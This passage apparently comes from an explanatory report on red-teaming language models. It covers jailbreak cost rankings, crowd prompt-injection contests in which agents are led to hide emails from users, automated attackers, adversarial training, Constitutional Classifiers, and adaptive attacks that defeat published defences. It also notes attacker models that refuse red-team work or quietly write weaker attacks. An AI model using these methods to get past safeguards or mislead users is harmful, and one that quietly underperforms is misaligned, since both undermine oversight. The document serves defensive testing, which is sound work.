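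Differences between domains can be as large as the improvement over time. Davies describes one model that took about five hours to break for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harms. The newest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to break. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

The institute attributes most of these gaps to how much each company has invested and where. Some filters cover only biology, where strict filtering blocks fewer harmless requests. General capability seems to matter much less. In data from a public contest, models' scores on a science benchmark accounted for only about 10% of the variation in their robustness.

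The latest published time is from May 2026, when The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. This isn't directly comparable to the seven hours for biology because the domain is different, but it suggests that at least one company's safeguards in a second domain are now about as strong as the biology safeguards on the stronger of those two models. The same article describes the team using software to send thousands of prompts to another system until its safeguards failed, so "expert time" increasingly means the time of an expert with an automated attacker.

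### Random search against expert guidance

In July 2026 FAR.AI published the tests behind its cost ranking. The tests compared random and expert-guided attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public jailbreaks. These can be combined in more than 10^8 valid ways, too many to try, so the team drew 1,000 combinations at random and one experienced red-teamer put together another 500 by hand, choosing the blocks that tend to work in practice.

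The team tried all 1,500 combinations on four leading models. The forbidden requests covered five domains of harm, with 72 requests in each: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half. It tested the rest on another 24 requests and then on the full 72. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

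| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random trials | Universal jailbreaks in 500 expert trials | Cost to find one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found; over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found; over $14,000 |

Expert guidance raised the hit rate about 12-fold on Grok and 26-fold on Gemini. But the two searches did best against the same models in the same domains, and Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited known weak points more efficiently rather than discovering new ones. The design made that result likely, because the expert had to use the same 67 blocks as the random search. An expert who wasn't limited to those blocks might have found something else entirely, as Microsoft's testers did with the video software.

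The counts are probably too low. In a sample of 600 answers checked by people, the automated judge had missed 23.6% of the real successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If those errors were spread evenly, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%. In biology the judge missed a third of real successes, so even a perfect attack would score only about 67% on average and usually fail to count as universal. No model had a universal jailbreak in biology, but this is weaker evidence of good safeguards than it looks. The misses were probably uneven, though, because ten of the expert's combinations passed in biology on an older model, Grok 4.3.

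The dollar figures cover the model's answers, but not the attacker's time or the work of building the toolkit. They also assume the attacker screens cheaply, as FAR.AI did. For Grok 4.5, that attacker would pay $102 to $206 for a universal jailbreak in a chosen domain other than biology, while one who skipped the screening would pay $719 to $954. When Timm and colleagues varied these assumptions, the prices changed but the ranking of the models did not. The answers were specific and relevant, but nobody checked systematically whether they were correct, so $58 is the price of getting a model to comply, not necessarily of getting useful help.

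### Why "over $14,000" is only a lower bound

Roughly, the cost of finding a universal jailbreak is

$$\text{price per attempt} \times \text{attempts per combination} \times \text{combinations tried before one works}.$$

About one random combination in 16 worked on Grok 4.5, so the last factor is easy to estimate. None worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so for those models the last factor could be anything from several hundred to infinity.

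A search that finds no universal jailbreaks still lets us estimate a minimum cost for finding one. Suppose a share $r$ of all combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random draws miss them all is $(1-r)^{1000}$, which is about 5% when $r$ is 0.3%. If more than 0.3% of combinations worked, the search would very probably have found one. An attacker who searches at random should therefore expect to try at least 330 or so combinations. FAR.AI's fuller calculation puts the cost at more than $14,200 per domain. This figure is the same wherever the search found nothing, including for Grok 4.5 in biology, so we can't use it to tell which of those models is stronger.

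The bound applies only to someone who draws at random from these 67 blocks. A person with a better method might need far fewer attempts. On Grok, the method made a large difference: roughly three in four of the expert's combinations worked, compared with one in 16 random ones. The expert's 500 failed attempts on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are useful additional evidence, but they reflect one person's ideas.

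FAR.AI also left out adaptive methods, which revise an attack based on the target's replies, because running them across so many combinations and requests would have cost too much. This matters most for the two models that came out best, since Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive methods can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute had already announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Gleave, a co-author of FAR.AI's study, later reported that a universal jailbreak had gotten GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

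This is consistent with the study, which presents its test as a minimum standard. A model may pass and still be insecure, but one that fails lacks protections that other companies already use. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* makes the similarly limited claim that the two models "held against every attack we ran".

### Paying a crowd

A public competition brings in people a company would not have thought to hire. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports that the top performer in Gray Swan's original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne.

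Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe one of the company's larger contests. Participants attacked AI agents that were shopping, writing code or clicking through web pages for a user. Participants controlled one piece of text the agent would read, such as an e-mail or a review. To win, they usually had to make the agent do something harmful and not reveal it in its final reply. In one scenario, the agent had to mark an e-mail about a contract deadline as read and omit it from its summary, so that the user would miss the deadline.

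Over about three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models 271,588 times and succeeded 8,648 times. Every model failed at least once, and attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The $40,000 prize pool works out to about 15 cents per attempt and less than $5 per success. That is cheap, but it excludes the cost of running the models and building the scenarios, and many participants were presumably unpaid.

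The number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so the crowd showed no sign of running out of attacks that worked. But many of the successful attacks were near copies of each other. One participant's template accounted for 63 of the successful attacks that the team later analysed, and it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A company that received those 63 transcripts would have learned about only one weakness, though an important one.

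The team then tried 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus and worked only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Testers with a limited budget can therefore learn a lot by reusing attacks that broke a strong model, since those collected from weak models are a poor test of a strong one. However, the sample of 44 attacks is small, and a few skilled people may have written most of them. Zou reports transfer rates of 15–50% from Gray Swan's earlier testing of agents, which produced 60,000 violations, or about one in every 25 conversations.

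Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to a single message, because participants could see the user's whole conversation and real attackers usually can't. That access does help, but the rates also average over beginners and people trying out bad ideas, so a skilled attacker could well do better than 0.5% against Opus even without it. The contest also left out attacks that develop over several exchanges, and most of the models ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

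Contests are becoming harder to run. In 2024, according to Kahn, clever participants could usually break even the best-defended chatbots within about a day, and they broke some open models in minutes. Attacking agents takes more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The company's contest in October 2026 offered $300,000 in prizes. Developers also run bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for reporting jailbreaks.

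The most recent contest figures are from the second half of November 2026, when Gray Swan had a crowd attack 24 models. Attacks succeeded least often against GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3% of attempts, and most often against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4%. If every attempt had the same 0.3% chance, an attacker would need about 230 tries for an even chance of at least one success. A patient person could make that many in an evening, and a program could make them much faster.

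Gray Swan also reuses attacks from its contests in private benchmarks. The newest results give the chance that a single attempt gets help with a weapon:

| Model, November 2026 | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

These rates count individual breaks, so they don't show whether any one strategy works across a whole domain. They also come from stored attacks, and an attack adapted to one of these models might succeed more often.

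### Models that write the tests

Automated attackers can try far more inputs than people can, and they can learn the weaknesses of a particular target. Perez and colleagues showed this in 2022 by training one model to provoke another. But an attacker learns to produce whatever its judge rewards. Padmakumar and colleagues point out that most such attackers learn from a classifier built to detect offensive or illegal content. They may provoke nothing but swearing, and they get little practice at making an agent leak data or write malicious code.

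Padmakumar and colleagues at NVIDIA trained a small model to attack other models, using written descriptions of many different goals. A language model wrote the scoring guide for each goal, so nobody had to build a separate detector for each one before training. The trained attacker succeeded more often than the same model had before training, including on kinds of failure it had not practised. The final tests targeted two small open models, so they don't show how the attacker would perform against a leading commercial system.

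Another difficulty is that most capable models have learned to refuse this sort of work. FAR.AI used a jailbroken model to draft its forbidden requests and needed open-weight models to rate them because commercial ones frequently refused. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such refusals can distort a test by comparing three ways of having models refine attacks on AI agents after each failure. The best method achieved its goal in 63.2% of tasks, and the attacking model refused to continue in 13.9%. The worst achieved its goal in 46.2% of tasks, and the attacking model refused to continue in 47.8%.

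An attacking model can write weak attacks without refusing the task, which is harder to detect than a refusal. In one set-up with GPT-5.1, the attacking model refused in only 3.6% of tasks, but its success rate still fell sharply, apparently because it wrote weaker attacks. A tester who looked only at the success rate would have thought the target was more resistant than it was. Before reporting a low success rate, testers should read a sample of the attacks and run the same attacker on a system they know to be weak.

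### Dividing a budget

If the hospital had $40,000 to test its medicines assistant, the prizes for a public contest would use up the whole budget, so the hospital would have to rely on the other methods.

It would make sense to spend about half on people, and to start with them. A pharmacist and an experienced red-teamer could attack the whole product, including any document uploads and the software around the model. They should begin with simple attacks, which real attackers are more likely to use and which Bullwinkel and colleagues found often work as well as sophisticated ones. FAR.AI's results also support starting with experts, because hand-picked attacks succeeded much more often than random ones.

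Perhaps a quarter could then go on automation. A program can rerun each failure the experts found with every drug in the formulary and with different wording, often enough to estimate its elicitation probability. A fixed test set built from these failures would cost very little, and the hospital could run it after every update. The hospital should keep the remaining quarter for attacks on the repaired assistant.

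A company worried about biological weapons should spend much more on specialists and adaptive search, because it has to expect patient, skilled attackers and a single universal jailbreak could be disastrous. It could also pay for a private contest, like those Gray Swan runs for AI companies. The participants are vetted and sign non-disclosure agreements, and they sometimes test models without their usual safeguards.

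Any such plan is a guess until results come in. Testers should then move money towards whichever method is finding the most new weaknesses per dollar, not counting near copies of earlier ones. If the pharmacist's second week produces only rewordings of the first week's failures, the hospital would do better to spend the third week's fee on the automated search or a different pharmacist.

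## Correcting the failures and attacking the correction

Suppose the hospital's experts have finished their first search and found transcripts in which the assistant approved too high a dose. In many of them, the patient mentions a painkiller in one message and a cold remedy with the same ingredient in the next, and the assistant doesn't add the two amounts together. The hospital now has to correct the assistant, then find out whether the correction holds against someone trying to get round it.

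### One round of the loop

Correction works as a loop. Testers attack the system, a judge labels the answers, and developers use the labelled answers to retrain the model or build a filter. Then the testers attack again. Training a model on inputs that attackers found is called adversarial training. If developers build a filter, someone has to decide how strict it should be.

Labelling transcripts for training takes more care than labelling them in a search for failures, because the model will learn any mistakes in the labels. The pharmacist who labels the hospital's transcripts should also label harmless questions about taking two products at once. Without these examples, the assistant might learn to refuse whenever a patient mentions two medicines.

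A filter usually gives each answer a score between 0 and 1 and blocks answers that score above a threshold. Suppose the assistant gives 10,000 answers a day, and 10 of them are violations. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter blocks 7 violations and 20 harmless answers. At 0.1, it blocks 9 violations and 300 harmless answers. The lower threshold stops two more violations a day but blocks 280 more harmless answers, or 140 for each additional violation stopped. Whether the lower threshold is better depends largely on what patients do when the assistant won't answer.

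Testers can begin the next attack by replaying the old transcripts, which will quickly expose a repair that failed completely. But they also need new attacks. *CART* (2026) describes an automated tester that uses each result to choose its next test. The tester found more failures than replaying fixed tests did on every model where the two were compared, and the difference was largest for agents.

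### Changing the model or filtering it

The hospital could retrain the assistant to add up doses, or leave it unchanged and filter its output. Retraining changes the model itself, so the correction remains even when someone runs an open-weight model without its filters. A retrained assistant can also tell the patient the right limit, while a filter can usually only block a wrong answer. However, retraining can weaken other abilities, and it may teach a model to hide a behaviour rather than lose it.

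Filters are easier to replace, and one filter can protect several models. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) explains another advantage of filters that check only the answer. An attacker can write a long message to persuade the model that a request is acceptable, but the persuasion has no effect on the filter because the filter doesn't receive that message.

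The filter's mistakes then become the weak point. To save harmless users trouble, Bayoumi and colleagues first used a classifier to pick out risky prompts and applied the protection only to those. The classifier cleared 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. The researchers then removed the classifier and applied the protection to every request.

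Neither method guarantees that a correction will spread to related failures. When Timm and colleagues compared two versions of Grok, none of the ten biological jailbreaks that their expert had found in the older version worked on the newer one. In each of the other four domains, the newer version had about as many universal jailbreaks as the older one, or more. Developers of the best-defended models use both trained refusals and several filters. Timm and colleagues credit those models' results to more than a year of repeated testing and improvement.

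### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made an early attempt to push this loop to its limit. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) used a deliberately simple bound. A language model added one sentence to a three-sentence story excerpt, and the new sentence must not describe anyone being injured. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise injuries and used it to filter the model's suggestions. They hoped to make failures extremely rare, as practice for systems in which a single failure could be catastrophic.

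The original classifier learned from 166,210 labelled excerpts of fan fiction. The team then attacked it in three ways:

- Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier scored as safe, which produced 1,492 training examples.
- GPT-3 paraphrased the contractors' passages, and the team kept the paraphrases that still got past the classifier. This added 12,514 examples.
- Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would lower the score. This added 4,904 examples.

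After each round, people labelled the new examples and the team trained a new classifier on everything collected so far. To keep the comparison fair, the team removed one ordinary example for every adversarial one it added.

They then set the threshold so low that the filter rejected any sentence the classifier gave more than about a 0.2% chance of being injurious, which meant also rejecting a quarter of harmless sentences. This would be intolerable in a chatbot, but it hardly mattered in a story generator, because the system could generate another sentence, and readers rated the filtered stories about as highly as the unfiltered ones.

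| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary test text | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless test text rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Finding a failure took about twice as long after the training. This is well supported for attacks with the tool, where the 95% confidence interval was 12 to 14 minutes before the training and 24 to 29 minutes after. It is less certain for attacks without the tool, where the average after the training could have been anywhere from 31 to 67 minutes.

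The team found no improvement on ordinary text, but the test could hardly have detected one. Two misses in 2,447 passages containing an injury are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the rate could have halved without anyone noticing. Even a sample of that size required 100,033 labelled passages, because only 2.4% contained an injury.

The team later said it had fallen well short of its aim and regretted the positive tone of its original announcement. The classifier still failed on randomly sampled text, and some of its failures were obvious. After publication, one researcher spent about 40 minutes with the tool and produced a sentence in which a man's eyes exploded and he died instantly. The final classifier put the chance of an injury at 0.10%, below even its very strict threshold.

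The team suspected that their method of collecting attacks was partly to blame. Contractors had to get the score as low as possible while keeping the passage injurious, so they mostly wrote borderline cases, such as an indirect reference to yesterday's violence. The classifier was therefore trained on few blatant injuries in unusual wording. The team had also updated the classifier only once while collecting the tool-assisted attacks, which let contractors reuse the same tricks. Some of the doubling may be because the classifier had learned to recognise the contractors' style.

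A follow-up check found that, at an ordinary threshold of 50%, the final classifier classified more than 99% of a held-out set of tool-assisted attacks as harmless, although most were injurious. The model was probably also too small to learn much from so few examples, so the project doesn't show that adversarial training can't work. It does show that attack times can double while serious failures remain easy to find.

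### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic later applied a similar loop to a much more serious bound, the one against helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) started from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the system should block and allow. For example, it allows explanations of school chemistry but not of how to purify a restricted chemical.

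A language model without safety training wrote questions and answers for each category. Other programs translated and paraphrased them and wrapped them in known jailbreaks, and an automated attacker wrote new ones. Anthropic used these examples to train one filter for users' messages and another for the model's answers. The output filter updates its score after every token, so it can stop an answer halfway through. When a new danger appears, developers can add a rule, generate new examples and retrain the filters without waiting for examples from real attackers.

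Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single attack that would get answers to ten forbidden questions. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody submitted one that answered all ten with even half the detail of an unprotected model. One report seemed to succeed because a software error let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had correctly signaled a stop.

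The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests to be usable, so Sharma and colleagues trained a more practical version. This version raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing costs by 23.7%. In automated tests, it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts that had not been used in its training, compared with 14% for the model without filters. However, the 3,000 hours of human attacks tested the prototype, not the later version with the low refusal rate.

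In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked the earlier design and found that, because one filter checked the question and the other checked the answer, an attacker could disguise each to look harmless by itself. The paper's "exchange classifier" reads the answer together with the question that prompted it.

This worked better but took 50% more compute, so they next used two stages. A classifier that needed little compute checked every conversation and passed the suspicious ones, about 10%, to a better classifier. For the final version, they replaced the first classifier with a probe, which needs almost no extra compute because it is a simple calculation on numbers the protected model already produces while writing its answer.

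Paid testers tried to get each version to answer eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a serious failure if it got the model to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Version | Serious failures | Queries sent | Failures per million queries | Refusals on real traffic | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) |
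|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final version, and nobody found an attack that answered all eight questions in enough detail.

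Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, with the 0.38% from 2025. This is a real improvement for users, but when they remeasured the earlier design with new thresholds and classifiers, it refused only 0.073% of requests. Most of the drop from 0.38% therefore can't be credited to the probe or the exchange classifier. The final version refused slightly more requests than the two versions before it. Its clearest advantage is that it takes about one-fortieth as much compute to run as the exchange classifier.

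A large paid crowd in the bounty programme attacked the two-stage version 569,000 times without finding a universal jailbreak. A footnote reports that experts outside the programme did find some, with substantial effort and automated tools. The final version's clean record in the same kind of programme is useful evidence, but its participants may also have missed universal jailbreaks.

### Thirteen failures against two

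The exchange classifier's failure rate was less than half that of the earlier design, but this comparison rests on only two failures. We can calculate how likely such a gap would be by chance.

Suppose that both versions were equally strong and that failures arrived at random, with the same small probability for every query. The exchange classifier received 226,000 of the 921,000 queries, or 24.5%, so each of the 15 failures had a 24.5% chance of landing on it. We would expect about 3.7 failures there. The probability of seeing two or fewer is

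$$\sum_{k=0}^{2}\binom{15}{k}(0.245)^k(0.755)^{15-k}\approx 0.25.$$

The one-sided p-value is about 0.25, meaning that if the exchange classifier had been no better than the earlier design, a result at least this favourable would still have occurred about one time in four. The same calculation for the final version, which had one failure in 198,000 queries, gives about 0.15.

The evidence is stronger if we pool the three newer versions, which had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, giving a p-value of about 0.045. But nobody planned that comparison in advance, and Anthropic changed the questions and the payments between tests. The assumption that failures arrive at random is also doubtful, because one talented tester can find several related attacks in a week, which makes the counts less informative than they look.

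Other details also suggest that the new design is stronger. Four attacks on the earlier design got answers to all eight questions, and testers reported that finding them took 27 hours on average. Only one such attack beat the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The new design also closes a specific gap that attackers had used, which is a good reason to expect improvement. It is probably stronger, but how much stronger can't be determined from the counts alone.

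### Attackers who know the defence

Anthropic paid people to attack its filters directly, but researchers often test a new defence on a published list of old jailbreaks. A defence can do very well on such a list because its developers have already seen those attacks or similar ones. A real attacker would design or adjust an attack to beat the particular defence, which is called an adaptive attack.

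In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

Several kinds of defence failed. Two that added instructions to the prompt let through as little as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but over 95% of adaptive ones. MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, let through 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. MELON runs an agent a second time with a hidden test prompt to check whether the agent has been hijacked. An attacker who knew nothing about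 MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and one who knew how it worked succeeded 95% of the time.

In an online contest, more than 500 human attackers collectively succeeded in every one of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. This compares a whole crowd with one program, so it doesn't mean that a typical participant would have beaten the program.

The same thing had already happened with image classifiers. In the 2010s, researchers found that changing a photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel it. Developers trained classifiers on a fixed collection of altered photographs. The classifiers learned to label those photographs correctly but failed again when someone computed new alterations against the retrained version.

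A better approach was to put the attacker inside the training:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big].$$

Here $x$ is a photograph, $y$ is its correct label, $f_\theta$ is the classifier with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ measures its error. At each step, an algorithm searches for the alteration $\delta$ that most increases the current classifier's error, and training then adjusts $\theta$ to reduce that error. Nasr and colleagues note that only this kind of training has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the set of alterations $\Delta$ that it searched.

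Defining $\Delta$ and searching it are both harder for language. For photographs, $\Delta$ can be every change that moves no pixel by more than a small amount, and a fast algorithm searches it well. The set of all ways to phrase a request has no comparably simple description, and automated searches through text are slow and unreliable. Redwood's contractors could write anything they liked, but Redwood updated the model only once during the final collection, so their attacks were closer to a fixed set than to an attacker that adapts throughout training.

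Nasr and colleagues did not limit how much computing power their attacks could use, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Their results also can't be used to rank the defences, because they come from different benchmarks. But the results do mean that a low attack success rate on a fixed list is very weak evidence of security.

### Layered defences in late 2026

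One response is to combine several defences, so that one may catch what another misses. If two layers let through shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the same attacks, the share that gets through both is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks will together miss only 1% if their failures are unrelated. If the correlation is 0.5, they will miss 5.5%.

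Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, point out that people usually assume the layers' failures have a low correlation because the layers look different. They attacked seven safeguards around Vicuna, a small older model, and checked which forbidden requests got past each one. The results of two independent runs of the same attack on the unprotected model had a correlation of 0.62, mostly because some requests are easier than others. No pair of safeguards was measurably less correlated than that.

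Five of the seven safeguards made no clear difference to the attack. One that queries the model with several slightly altered copies of the prompt lowered the attack's success rate from 74% to 65%. The other, a separate model that judges prompts and answers, lowered it to 3%. A different attack with a thirtieth of the budget got past that separate model 19% of the time. Someone who tested only the first attack would have greatly overestimated the protection it gave.

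Some combinations work better. Cunningham and colleagues found that combining the probe with an external classifier blocked more attacks than either did alone, and that the probe's scores were less correlated with an external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores were with each other. They measured this on about 7,000 stored exchanges from human attackers, so it doesn't show how well an attacker targeting both would do, though the bounty results are encouraging.

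Bayoumi and colleagues tested a layered defence against an attacker who could try again. The defence marks the user's message as data rather than instructions, adds a safety reminder, and has the model check its own answer in a fresh context. The table compares it with two simpler defences on 300 harmful requests. The fixed test used one prompt for each request, and the adaptive attacker had up to ten attempts.

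| Defence | Qwen 2.5 7B: fixed → adaptive | Llama 3.1 8B: fixed → adaptive | Harmless prompts refused (Qwen, Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% → 74.3% | 21.7% → 47.7% | 9.6%, 8.0% |
| Safety reminder only | 23.3% → 60.3% | 8.0% → 16.3% | 10.8%, 22.8% |
| Marking text as data only | 20.3% → 56.7% | 7.0% → 31.3% | 12.4%, 13.6% |
| Layered defence | 9.7% → 45.0% | 4.0% → 11.7% | 19.6%, 25.6% |

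The layered defence had the lowest failure rates throughout, mainly because it checked the model's answer. It still failed on nearly half the requests to Qwen. On Llama, the fixed test could not distinguish between the two simpler defences, but the adaptive attacker beat one about twice as often as the other. The stronger of the two also refused many more harmless prompts, so a buyer would have needed both adaptive attacks and a refusal test to see the trade-off between blocking attacks and answering harmless prompts.

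Most of the increase came from having more attempts. In a sample of 100 requests to Qwen with the layered defence, the attacker succeeded on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it could not, so hiding the reason for a refusal would have helped very little.

Stronger defences also refused more harmless prompts for each point they took off the attack success rate. On Qwen, the safety reminder cut adaptive attack success by 11.7 points for each additional percentage point of harmless prompts refused, while the layered defence cut it by only 2.9 points. The first figure is shaky because it rests on three extra refusals out of 250. The harmless prompts were chosen to sound alarming, so ordinary users would get fewer refusals than the table shows.

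Agents have done even worse. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that browse the web for a user. The attacker controlled part of a page, knew how the defence worked and could revise the attack for up to ten rounds. Attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average across 21 defence set-ups, 10 for agents that see only screenshots and 11 for agents that also receive information from the page's code. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the harmful action, such as downloading a file, rather than just clicking the wrong button.

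These tests used small models or research defences, so their rates don't apply to the best commercial systems. They are more useful as a warning about method, because each defence looked much better before someone attacked it directly.

### Is a higher price a form of security?

Defenders reasonably reply that a safeguard can be useful without stopping every attacker, because many people will give up if an attack takes too much time, money or skill. Bayoumi and colleagues say they aimed to make attacks harder, not to prevent them altogether. Nasr and colleagues, who broke every defence they tried, also accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attackers. Even cryptography mostly relies on making attacks difficult rather than impossible, but breaking a good cipher would take more computing power than anyone has, while a few days on rented chips may be enough to break a language model's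 defences.

The argument depends on what the attacker actually has to pay. Suppose that several models could help with the same harmful task, that breaking model $j$ costs $C_j$, and that $m$ people share the resulting jailbreak. The cost for each of them is then only

$$\frac{\min_j C_j}{m}.$$

The model with the weakest safeguards matters because attackers can choose their target. In the random search by Timm and colleagues, Grok 4.5 cost about $58 to break and the two strongest models over $14,000. If Grok can do the job, raising the price of breaking Claude from $14,000 to $100,000 helps only to the extent that Claude would have been more useful to the attacker. The developer of the most capable model therefore has the most to gain from strong safeguards, and everyone else's safety depends partly on the competent model with the weakest ones.

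If one expert spends 100 hours creating a jailbreak and then posts it online, the next user needs only a few minutes. The effort of creating a jailbreak therefore matters mainly if the developer can find and block it before many people use it. A jailbreak that a criminal group keeps to itself may last longer, but the group has to do all the work of creating it.

Counting only the successful tester's hours can also understate the cost of an attack. The person who found the one serious failure in Anthropic's final version reported 30 hours of work, which would cost $1,500 at an assumed $50 an hour. All the testers together spent about 1,736 hours, or roughly $87,000. An attacker can't know in advance that they will be the lucky or talented one, so the larger figure is a better guide to what a random tester should expect, though it is very uncertain because it comes from a single event. Either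 cost would deter someone acting on a whim but wouldn't stop a well-funded group.

Automation can make an old estimate useless. Bayoumi and colleagues needed about four minutes on one consumer graphics card to attack a request, and the UK AI Security Institute has automated the search for universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems. Developers could respond by banning accounts that send many suspicious messages. Most filters judge each message separately, which lets an attacker keep making small changes until one works. A system could instead group similar messages and block the whole group. But *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) rejects this as a solution and notes that attackers could also try to make such a system block innocent users.

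The effort needed to break a model is therefore a sensible measure of protection against people with limited resources, provided that the estimate comes from recent tests by adaptive attackers and no equally useful model is easier to break. Those conditions are often realistic for the hospital, where a patient who wants approval for an unsafe dose is unlikely to spend 30 hours on it. They are much less realistic for biological weapons, where one determined group could do enormous harm by succeeding once.

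### When to stop

Since the hospital can't wait for proof that no failures remain, it needs another reason to stop. It could adopt this rule:

Testing can stop when attackers who know how the current safeguards work have spent at least the budget in the threat model, and the last third of their effort has produced no new kind of serious violation. The attackers must also still be able to break a copy of the system that has a known weakness. A new kind of serious violation, or any change to the safeguards, restarts the count.

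The budget condition ties the test to a real attacker's resources. In the hospital's threat model, a patient can send fifty messages about each drug, and the $10,000 the hospital kept for this stage can pay for far more testing than that. A company worried about a government's weapons programme can't match its attacker's budget. It will have to stop for lack of money or time, and it should say so rather than present the end of the test as a sign of safety.

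Counting kinds of violation, not transcripts, prevents near copies from hiding progress or the lack of it. A statistical estimate that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's helps here. If testers have found $n$ violations and $f_1$ kinds have turned up exactly once, the chance that the next violation will be of a new kind is roughly

$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

Suppose the hospital's testers find 40 violations of 12 kinds, and 6 of those kinds appear only once. About 15% of further violations would then be of a kind nobody has seen, so it is too early to stop testing. If instead almost every kind had appeared many times, they would be close to exhausting what their methods can find.

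Other methods might still find more, so the rule also requires checking the attackers. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports three runs of an automated attacker that learned from its own results. By the twelfth round, its attacks on each forbidden behaviour were 37% to 39% less varied, though its success rate was still higher than at the start. Part of the drop reflected changes in the length of the attacks, but the attacker also relied more on one kind of framing. A tester watching only the success rate would have missed this. New findings can stop appearing because the attacker keeps repeating similar attacks, as Redwood's contractors did.

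The hospital can use the known weakness to check its testers. It can keep a copy of the assistant that still fails to add up doses from two products, and give it to them without saying what is wrong. If they can't break that copy, their failure to break the repaired assistant means very little. The hospital should also bring in at least one person who took no part in the earlier rounds and so hasn't learned the other testers' habits.

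If every repair to the assistant leads to another kind of dosing error, the hospital should stop patching it and redesign the product. An ordinary program could add up the doses and compare the total with the licence, leaving the language model to explain the result.

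## What a test without failures shows

Suppose instead that the repair works. The testers write 520 new questions and ask the assistant each one once, and the pharmacist finds no violations in the answers. That is a realistic size for a test, since AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, also has 520. Finding no violations makes a high failure rate implausible, and the hospital can calculate the highest rate that is still plausible.

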